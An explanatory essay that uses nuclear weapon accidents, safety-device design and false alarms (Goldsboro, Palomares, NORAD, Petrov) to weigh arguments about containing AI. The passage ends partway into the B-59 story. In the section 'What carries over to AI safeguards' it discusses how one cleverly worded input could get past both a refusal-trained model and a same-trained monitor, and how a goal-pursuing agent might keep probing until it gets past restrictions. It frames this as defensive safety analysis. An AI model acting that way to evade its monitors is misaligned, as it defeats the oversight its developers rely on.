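# Nuclear weapons accidents and near misses as a warning about containing AI

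## The argument from nuclear accidents to AI

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Nine states have them today. Almost every other country has promised not to acquire them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The states with nuclear weapons guard them heavily and allow very few people to order their use.

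The US government officially recognises 32 serious accidents with its own nuclear weapons, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' *Introduction* to a set of 2023 articles on near misses. Some of the bombs still lie in swamps or on the seabed off American coasts. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study by the London research institute Chatham House, examines cases in which states came close to using nuclear weapons, 13 of them since 1962 according to the Taipei Times (2014). Its main finding is that the probability of inadvertent use is higher than most people had assumed.

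Several writers on AI argue that if governments could not keep full control of a technology as rare, expensive and frightening as nuclear weapons, nobody should expect to keep full control of AI. The best-known version of this argument comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and became head of Microsoft AI in 2024. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, made a narrower and more technical case in 2019.

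### Terms, and three separate claims

The glossary of Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023) defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. This includes treaties, laws and company culture as well as off-switches, and it applies both to stopping a technology from spreading to new users and to limiting the harm it does once people have it. Engineers often use "containment" more narrowly, for a sealed computing environment that a program cannot leave. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) rejects that reading for AI in general, though he thinks rogue malware and engineered pathogens do need a sealed box.

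"Broken arrow" is the US military's term for a serious accident involving a nuclear weapon, such as its loss, burning or unintended detonation. The Pentagon reserves the term for the worst accidents and has other names, such as "Bent Spear" and "Empty Quiver", for some similar events, but in ordinary speech people call them all broken arrows. A near miss is an event that could have led to a nuclear detonation or a nuclear war but did not. Some events are both, such as the 1961 accident in which a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The 1983 missile warning that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false was a near miss but not a broken arrow, because no weapon had moved.

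Neither list is complete. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of American nuclear accidents, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that the official list of 32 accidents contains inaccuracies and omits important events. Historians have almost no documents on Soviet accidents and depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official accounts. Even so, Podvig (2025), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, is fairly certain that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known.

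People who cite this history as a warning about AI may be making any of three claims. The spread claim is that a powerful technology will keep spreading, whatever its first owners do. The safeguard claim is that safeguards on a technology will sometimes fail, even when few people hold it. The oversight claim is that when a safeguard fails, the human in charge will not reliably catch it.

None of these implies another. A country with the only bomb in the world could still drop it by accident, and ten more countries could build bombs without ever having an accident. The evidence on each is also different: the number of nuclear-armed states bears on spread, broken arrows on safeguards, and false alarms on oversight. The record on oversight is mixed. According to the Chatham House study, as quoted in the Taipei Times, individual decisions "on several occasions saved the day", often in breach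 of protocol. In those cases a human caught the failure, but not in the way the system's designers had planned.

### Suleyman: the exception that leaks

Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar start from the generalisation that nearly every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. Suleyman's 2024 essay gives examples. In the 1440s Johannes Gutenberg had the only printing press of its kind in Europe; fifty years later the continent had about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold just 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile in 1885, and a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman also argues that inventors have little control over what happens to their inventions. In the opening of the book's third chapter, "The Containment Problem", which the publisher reprinted as *FROM THE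 PAGE* (2025), he remarks that the designers of the atomic bomb had as little power to prevent a nuclear war decades later as Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes.

Nuclear weapons look like a counterexample, and he partly concedes this. He said in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) that they are very expensive and complicated, and that whoever wants one must get hold of dangerous radioactive material. Governments have also spent some seventy years watching enrichment plants and restricting the relevant knowledge. A chapter summary on the blog survival8, *The Real Problem Isn't Invention. It's Containment* (2026), lists the weapons' obvious horror, treaties, and luck as further reasons they haven't spread widely. He also told Marketplace that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven, but the second figure is wrong. The usual count is nine, which is the number Henry Kissinger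 and Graham Allison give in *The Path to AI Arms Control*.

He then takes back much of the concession. In the 2024 essay he points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the states that keep trying to build their own, and a long series of accidents and close calls that governments have underreported. He names the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the disappearance of nuclear materials from a US government employee's car in 2017. He concludes that nuclear weapons are at best "a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread.

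The two events differ in kind. The Cuban crisis was a confrontation between governments that came close to war, so it is mainly evidence about oversight. The 2017 case involved material rather than a weapon, so it was neither a broken arrow nor a near miss, but it does show a safeguard failing. If the survival8 summary is right, the book has closer examples in safety switches that failed and a submarine officer whose refusal prevented a catastrophe, presumably Vasily Arkhipov aboard the Soviet submarine B-59.

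Finally, Suleyman argues that AI mostly lacks whatever has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. It is software, and no one needs uranium to copy it. In an interview with NPR, KALW's *Leading voice in AI, who worries about its consequences, favors regulating it* (2023), he pointed out that the cost of the microchip had fallen a millionfold in fifty years and asked what would happen if the cost of intelligence followed the same curve. He told Marketplace that about 20 organisations could train the most powerful models at the time, and that within a decade 200 million people might be able to. If nuclear weapons were only partly contained despite being the hardest technology to copy, AI will be much harder to contain because it is the easiest.

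That forecast is strong for older models but weaker for the newest ones, as Suleyman's own numbers show. A millionfold fall in the cost of computation over fifty years is six orders of magnitude. In the 2024 essay he reports that the computation used to train large models grew by nine orders of magnitude in a single decade. Frontier developers have therefore increased their use of computation far faster than it has become cheaper. A given level of ability does get cheap, and people can copy a finished model at almost no cost, but it does not follow that millions of people will be able to build the most advanced systems of their day.

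Suleyman uses the accidents to argue that nuclear weapons are a poor exception to the rule that technologies spread, but the accidents are failures of safeguards. When a bomb falls into a field, its owner loses control of it for a while, but nobody else acquires it. Because "containment" covers both safeguards and spread, readers can easily mistake evidence that safeguards fail for evidence that technologies spread. Nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades, which is a fairly good result for limiting spread. The nuclear case therefore gives less support to the thesis Suleyman cares about most, that AI will reach everybody, than to one he discusses less, that the organisations which already have AI will sometimes lose control of it.

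He still argues that people should try to contain AI. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" but ends by asserting that, for everyone's sake, "containment must be possible". The "must" expresses a need rather than a finding, and most of the book's historical evidence suggests that containment is not possible. He therefore proposes ten steps, including audits, safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, and an AI counterpart to the nuclear treaties. Nuclear history thus serves as both a warning and a model in his argument. In the NPR interview, he listed nuclear safety, airline safety and electricity among the fields where societies had responded to an alarming new technology with rigorous rules.

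By late 2025 his emphasis had moved. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) discusses AI that far exceeds human ability and asks how anyone will contain such a system (secure and control it), "let alone align" it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). The phrasing treats containment as the minimum and alignment as a further demand, so commentators can fairly read it as putting containment first, though Suleyman does not explicitly rank them. He writes that developers will have to do both, constantly and without end, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how. He proposes building systems for particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, with real limits on their autonomy, because these should be easier to contain.

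In 2023 he was concerned with containing a technology loose in society. By 2025 he was mostly concerned with containing a system that a developer already holds and may fail to control, although he still worried about "garage tinkerers". The broken arrows are a closer precedent for this later problem than the printing press is.

### Maas: two hopeful lessons and a grim one

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) asks the narrower question of whether states could prevent, channel or contain the use of AI by their armed forces. He draws three lessons from states' attempts to control nuclear weapons.

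One lesson is that states can slow or counter the proliferation of a weapon by turning disapproval of it into settled norms, rules and institutions. Another concerns epistemic communities, political scientists' term for networks of experts who share an understanding of a technical problem and can bring it to governments. Maas argues that such communities, when they organise, can effectively set arms control in motion.

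In his remaining lesson, the one writers on AI risk tend to remember, he argues that many military uses of AI will stay prone to normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise from a system's own complexity and tight coupling. He infers from this that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The term refers to the requirement that a person understand what a weapon system does and be able to decide or stop it, which has been a central demand in diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. His inference links the safeguard claim to the oversight claim. If an accident comes from interactions that nobody foresaw, the person at the controls may not understand what is happening until it is too late to act, so requiring a person there will not be enough.

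Two of Maas's three lessons are therefore encouraging, and they directly concern proliferation. Suleyman treats the limited number of nuclear states as an awkward exception, but Maas sees it partly as an achievement that others could repeat. A later briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, develops this hopeful view. It recommends norms that stigmatise dangerous AI, as the non-proliferation treaty helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons, and expert communities to support those norms.

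The three lessons are compatible. A treaty might restrict a military AI system to five governments, and each of them might still have accidents with it. Maas writes about many military applications of AI rather than AI in general, and he grants that there are key differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Objections to the analogy

There is a growing critical literature on those differences. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that analysts have compared AI with at least fifty other things, and that the nuclear comparison appears to have become the dominant one. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

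The most common objection is about cost. In the NPR interview, Steve Inskeep asked Suleyman whether containment is impossible, given that bombs are hard and expensive to make while AI keeps getting cheaper. Suleyman answered that this was exactly the challenge. He can agree because his argument already assumes this difference. The falling cost of AI supports his claim that it will spread, but weakens his proposed remedy. Non-proliferation works largely because inspectors can find and count enrichment plants and fissile material. A copied file leaves nothing comparable to inspect, so a treaty modeled on nuclear ones would have to cover something else, such as the chips or the companies.

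Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear non-proliferation, focuses on who decides and how the harm comes about. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model, and any damage comes later, when other people use it for attacks or fraud. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a general, improvable capability. This difference weakens the safeguard claim. Broken arrows are unintended, whereas a company releases a model on purpose, so accident statistics are of little use for understanding the harm that follows. They are still relevant to systems that a company is trying to contain or keep within bounds.

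Gibbons finds the comparison useful on oversight. In both fields a single person can make a decision that affects millions, and the public dislikes this. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of the US Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. But this worry is about concentrated authority rather than an operator who misses a fault, so her point supports changing who decides more than it supports Maas's doubts about human control.

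Unlike a bomb, AI is also general-purpose. The designers of a nuclear weapon can say in one sentence what must never happen: it must not explode without an order. No one can do the same for a system that writes software, gives medical advice and runs errands online. Suleyman accepts this too, writing in the book that a general technology will always be much harder to contain than a single-task one "stuck in a tiny niche" (quoted in Mitcham and Fuchs, 2024, *AI's Wave*). For the safeguard claim, this is a reason to expect more failures with AI than with bombs, but also a reason to doubt that failures of bomb safety resemble AI failures closely enough to be a guide.

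Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* have mostly criticized its history and its remedies. Mitcham and Fuchs say that historians of technology would find the image of unstoppable waves simplistic. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, argues in his review for Air University Press that Suleyman overstates the threat and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt step by step. Both criticisms concern Suleyman's claim about how technology spreads. If adoption is slower and more uneven than the wave metaphor implies, institutions will have more time to respond, but neither review gives a reason to expect fewer accidents.

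Reviewers are more critical of the ten steps. Worley thinks most of them unattainable, and Mitcham and Fuchs call many of them naive. They argue that a moon landing was a hard engineering problem, while an international safety programme for AI would be a "wicked problem" with no agreed solution, and they doubt that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI work and stop it. In *The Coming Wave*, a review for a US military journal, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept Suleyman's diagnosis but not his reliance on the nation-state, because no single state could contain technologies that almost anyone may come to use. These objections do not undermine any of the three claims. If the objections are right, the outlook is worse than Suleyman allows, since the technology would keep spreading and the measures he proposes to slow it would not work. Suleyman replies in the 2024 essay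 that containment is a first step and not a final answer.

Kissinger and Allison read the nuclear record more optimistically. They write that in 1945 no one thought it conceivable that the world would go seven decades without another nuclear attack, and that it seemed even less likely that only nine states would have nuclear weapons almost eight decades later. They regard this as one of America's most significant achievements and as a reason to try arms control for AI. Their reading counts against a pessimistic claim about proliferation, but not against the claim about safeguards, because the broken arrows happened during those same decades. Suleyman answers that avoiding outright catastrophe is not the same as containment, and the Chatham House report reasons similarly when it multiplies a small probability by an enormous consequence. The two camps can agree on every incident and still disagree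 about whether a technology counts as contained when no disaster has happened, or only when the people in charge could have prevented one without luck.

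## Weapons accidents and the safety devices inside the bomb

After many accidents, specialists took the bombs apart to see which components had operated, and their findings help show how far luck prevented a disaster. Many of these specialists worked at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety devices in US warheads. Schlosser drew heavily on their reports and recollections for his history, *Command and Control* (2013).

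### Always and never

The book's central problem is the always/never dilemma. Commanders need a weapon that always detonates when they order it to and never otherwise, but a feature that serves one aim can harm the other. Schlosser gave the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists an example. If crews store the nuclear core outside the weapon, an accident cannot cause a nuclear explosion, but in a war they would lose time inserting the core.

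Early American bombs had removable nuclear cores. These bombs were involved in many accidents, but the Sandia engineer Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an account of weapon safety, that the accidents carried little risk of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to the "sealed pit", which kept the nuclear material permanently inside the weapon. From then on, safety depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

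The armed services and the engineers weighed safety against reliability differently, partly because they answered for different failures. Any added switch could break and turn the warhead into a dud, so the Army resisted a new safety switch for missile warheads. Pride was also a factor. According to a safety history by the Sandia engineer William Stevens, which the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published, Sandia staff called such devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

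The two groups also had different information. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Accidents and the bomb* (2014) that the Air Force eventually stopped telling Sandia about all of its accidents. He applies the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which the builders of a technology know how it can fail, while its committed users see only the finished results and trust it most. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero", and that a Sandia study six months later described safety as a matter of "playing percentages".

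### Goldsboro, January 1961

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air, when it developed a fuel leak during refuelling. It lost 37,000 pounds of fuel within minutes, and the pilot lost control while preparing to land in North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. As the aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell out.

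A deliberate drop would have started a fixed sequence of events inside each bomb. Bickelman, a Sandia engineer who reached the base the next night, recorded in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) how far the sequence had gone in each bomb.

| Step in a deliberate drop | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pull the safing pins by a cord from the cockpit | The break-up pulled them | The break-up pulled them |
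| Rods slide out as the bomb leaves, starting a pulse generator | Yes | Yes |
| Low-voltage battery fires | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opens | Yes | No |
| Timer runs for 42 seconds | Yes | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery fires | Yes | No |
| Crew turn the Arm/Safe switch to "arm" | Stayed at "safe" | Never electrically armed |
| Firing unit charges | No | No |

The nose of Bomb 1 struck the ground hard enough to trigger the firing circuit. If its Arm/Safe switch had been at "arm", the bomb would have exploded at full power. Bomb 2 hit the ground too early to explode at full power, whatever the position of its switch. The switch's indicator had turned to "arm", which alarmed the disposal team, but a laboratory examination showed that the impact had broken the switch and that its contacts had never closed.

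In 1969 Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the accident. He corrected several errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed with its main point. Three of Bomb 1's four safety devices had failed to stop the sequence, and only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones thought a short circuit during a mid-air break-up could plausibly have armed that switch too, and he judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert.

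Counts of how many safety devices failed vary. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that five of six interlocks had failed, a claim quoted in *Brush with Catastrophe?*, a local history of the crash. All these counts are somewhat misleading, because the timer and the pressure switch respond to the bomb's fall and would have operated in any long enough drop. Only the safing pins and the Arm/Safe switch depended on what the crew intended. Bomb 1 therefore had two real barriers against detonation in an accidental drop, and the plane's break-up removed one of them.

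Sources disagree about how reliable the remaining barrier was. Bickelman wrote in 1961 that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". A sceptic quoted in the online discussion *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* argues that the switch could turn only if two crew members applied aircraft power to it in a specific way. That was the intended route, but Weaver points out that loose wires in a crash could supply the same 28 volts, and that a crew member could knock the control by accident. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer recalls thirty-odd incidents of such switches operating inadvertently.

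Nobody can calculate a probability for Goldsboro from those incidents without knowing the total number of flights, but they show that the switch was a poor device to depend on alone. The Air Force had already approved a better one but had not yet fitted it to these two bombs. When another B-52 crashed in California a few weeks later, its bombs had the new switch, but a battery inside one of them still fired, probably because a short circuit bypassed the switch.

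### Palomares, Tybee and Damascus

The safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion at Palomares in southern Spain, but not radioactive contamination. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker, and seven airmen died. One bomb landed nearly intact. The conventional explosives in two others went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the surrounding land. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy did not recover it until 7 April.

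American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation but left contaminated ground behind. In 2015 Spain and the United States signed a non-binding statement of intent to remove more of it. By 2023 none of that soil had been removed, and Spain formally asked the United States to begin. The US did not end airborne alert until 1968, after another B-52 carrying four bombs crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland.

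Some weapons were never recovered. In February 1958 a B-47 bomber collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia, and its crew dropped a hydrogen bomb into the water off Tybee Island before landing. Nobody has found it, and people still argue about whether it contained a nuclear core. A list posted by a reader beneath Wellerstein's 2013 article includes a B-47 that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two nuclear cores aboard. Part of Goldsboro's Bomb 2, containing highly enriched uranium, remains deep in the mud, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

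The accident at the centre of Schlosser's book began during routine maintenance of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, on 18 September 1980, when an airman dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about seventy feet, bounced, and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later, fuel vapour exploded in the silo and killed one man. The nuclear policy expert Bruce Blair (2014) writes in *Mad Fiction* that the blast threw the nine-megaton warhead a thousand feet into the air. The warhead landed nearby, intact and without leaking radioactive material.

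The warhead's safeguards held at Damascus, but nothing around it was designed to make a dropped tool harmless. Recovering a warhead after an accident can add to the danger. At a Minuteman silo in South Dakota in 1964, a technician repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse, which set off a small rocket that knocked a warhead 75 feet to the silo floor. Sandia's investigators worried that static electricity from careless lifting might then make the accident worse.

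### How engineers changed the bomb

Palomares illustrates one of the basic protections, called one-point safety. A nuclear bomb sets off a shell of conventional explosive at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. If a crash or fire sets the shell off at only one point, the core should scatter without a significant nuclear explosion. One-point safety does not protect against a short circuit that sends a firing signal to all the detonators, which was the danger at Goldsboro.

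The Pentagon had trouble deciding how safe was safe enough. Weaver reports that an early study proposed tolerating one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set stricter and clearer limits for each weapon:

- In normal storage and handling, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
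- In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so the total risk depends on how many accidents there are. If a thousand weapons that just met the standard each had one accident, the chance of at least one detonation would be about one in a thousand. Nobody could confirm from experience that a weapon met the standard, because that would take millions of accidents. So engineers needed a design whose behaviour they could predict even in conditions they had not foreseen.

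Sandia's new safety department burned and crushed weapon components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers displayed the damaged parts to persuade visiting officials. Their new design approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, rests on the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

For isolation, a metal barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the bomb and keeps stray electricity out. The arming signal passes through the barrier by way of a strong link, a tough mechanical switch. Under the principle of incompatibility, this switch responds only to a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If damage destroys the strong link, it should fail in the safe position. Inoperability comes from a weak link, a component the bomb needs in order to fire, which designers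 deliberately make vulnerable to heat or other damage. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, an accident severe enough to defeat the strong link should already have broken the weak link and disabled the bomb.

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that address deliberate misuse by preventing anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. Engineers developed them for American weapons stationed overseas, where allied forces were about to be trained to use the weapons. Two separate codes can enforce the rule that no one may arm a weapon alone. In 1961, Stevens also saw that the military's manuals were so thorough that a malicious insider might learn from them how to get around the controls, and he recommended restricting them and removing unnecessary detail.

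Older weapons remained a concern for years after engineers had learned how to build safer ones. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, warned in a letter that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. Stevens recalled that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded mostly with "delaying actions", and that the display of burned components infuriated some defence officials. Another review identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history completed in 1987 still described the same four weapons as a concern.

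The Short-Range Attack Missile, carried on B-52s, became a public issue only after Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported on it. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned it from bombers on peacetime alert in 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter. Cost and lack of space contributed to such delays. According to a summary of a 1998 Sandia paper on the website The President and the Bomb, many early weapons had no room for strong links. But ignorance explains little of the delay, because the engineers had identified the dangers long before.

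### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand incidents

The 32 official broken arrows all date from 1950 to 1980. Schlosser obtained another Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. Stevens and his colleague Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's leading safety engineers, first saw it when Schlosser showed it to them. Blair cites at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, which does not conflict with the document's total because that total counts events.

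Most of the gap comes from how the two lists define an accident. The official list covers only unauthorised launches or releases, fires, explosions, radioactive leaks and nuclear detonations, while the longer one also includes minor handling mistakes. Neither list measures how close a weapon came to exploding. Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no core. Lightning striking a nuclear missile might be more dangerous than those accidents, but would not by itself qualify for the official list.

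At least one accident was left out even though it fits the Pentagon's own definition. In January 1961 a fuel fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter at Lakenheath, an American air base in England. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's explosives went off. Schlosser says the American and British governments both denied that it had happened. Using 32 as the number of times the safeguards nearly failed therefore includes harmless accidents and leaves out some dangerous ones. Using 1,000 would exaggerate the danger far more, since many of those entries are trivial.

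### What carries over to AI safeguards

The most useful lesson for AI is that safety barriers should fail independently. In a tutorial on weapon safety, the Sandia engineer Jeffrey Brewer describes building several layers of protection, each with different causes of failure. If two barriers each fail in one accident out of a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one accident out of a million. But the second barrier adds almost no protection if the same fire destroys both.

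AI developers can ask the same question of their own safeguards. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to monitor it. If both models had the same training, one cleverly worded input may get past both, and the company has fewer barriers than it thinks. A network restriction enforced by separate hardware would be more independent. Developers can also copy the way strong and weak links fail. If the monitor stops working, the model should lose access to outside systems until someone restores it. Short-lived passwords that only a working monitor can renew would do this.

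The most serious limit of the comparison is that a bomb does not act on its own. A strong link works because an accident is very unlikely to produce the right signal. An AI agent pursuing a goal might keep trying different ways past a restriction until one succeeds. Because the same persistence might defeat several barriers, engineers cannot simply multiply the barriers' failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail. PALs are a better precedent than strong links because their designers expected deliberate attempts to get past them. Stevens's concern about manuals also applies, since a model may have learned from published descriptions of the safeguards meant to restrain it.

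An AI system can also be harder to shut down safely than a bomb. A bomb that no longer works is safe from accidental nuclear detonation, but switching off an AI system that people rely on could cause harm. However, developers can test software in thousands of simulated failures, which Sandia could never do with complete nuclear weapons. Those tests are informative only if the system behaves the same way in real use.

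A lost bomb is also harder to use than a stolen model. The Tybee bomb has been missing since 1958, and there is no sign that anyone has recovered it. A finder would need to raise it, repair it and perhaps supply a core. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model straight away on suitable computers, without any safeguards that existed only on the developer's machines. The developer would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

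## False alarms and the people who judged them

The safety devices inside a bomb prevent a detonation that nobody ordered, but they don't stop a leader from ordering a nuclear strike because a warning system has wrongly reported an enemy attack. Preventing such a strike depends on whether people can recognise the false warning in time.

### From the sensor to the president

In the United States around 1980, the first sign of a Soviet attack would have come from satellites that detect the heat of missile exhaust. They gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory. Radars gave about 15 minutes, and the warning could be as short as three minutes for missiles fired by a submarine near the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The data went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks. NORAD sent its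 analysis to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. All three also received data directly from some of the sensors, so their officers could compare NORAD's numbers with other data.

Podvig explains in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that duty officers held a telephone conference if something looked like a threat. They held 1,500 to 2,000 of these a year in 1979 and 1980, and judged fewer than 100 of the events each year to be possible threats to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior commanders and could launch airborne command posts. Nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference, which would have added the president and given him perhaps three to seven minutes to decide whether to order retaliation.

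### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow leaked into the live warning display. The popular story that an operator loaded the wrong training tape is incorrect. Nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

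The alarm was unusually convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, not a local fault. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches. NORAD staff later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

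The 1980 alarms had a different cause. To keep a continuous check on the circuits, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message with a field for the number of incoming missiles, which normally read zero. A failing 46-cent chip apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the reserve command centre's showed 9,000, a figure that stray twos do not explain.

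The serious alarm came on 3 June. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. According to a Senate report, the command's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and a few minutes later 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit.

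According to the same Senate report, all the command posts believed by then that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. When the error came back three days later, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

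Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that another fault might cause another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. No such step was taken, but Podvig is less impressed by how the officers handled the alert. They could see that the sensors showed no attack, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists required them to react to it. No checklist included the option of deciding that the display was broken.

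In the best-known story from these months, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning. His military assistant reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, the assistant told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Sources disagree about which alarm prompted the call. The National Security Archive originally placed it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began before three in the morning and its false counts of 200 and 2,020 are close to the ones Brzezinski heard.

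### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked alarms from the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites. One satellite reported a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, give sunlight as the probable cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. But that night, close to the equinox, the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite were in line. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight into the sensors, creating bright patches that looked like missile exhaust.

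Petrov believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also had reason to distrust the equipment. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time on Oko's programs, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes, but this was weak evidence at first because radar could not have seen real missiles until some minutes later.

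Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that he may have done so. His report alone almost certainly could not have led to a launch. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. Soviet planners had also built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. A warning could prompt a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate, but they would not have launched until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden and colleagues, however, call the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

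A wrong report from Petrov could still have done harm. It would have seemed to confirm an attack to nervous leaders, and American intelligence might have noticed any Soviet preparations that followed. His reasoning also depended on the false alarm showing only a few missiles. At NORAD in November 1979, the screen was full of missiles, and an officer who applied the same rule would have concluded that the attack was real.

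### What happened aboard B-59

Most of the evidence about submarine B-59 comes from recollections recorded decades later. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. According to the National Security Archive, a retired American captain who took part later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the crew below.

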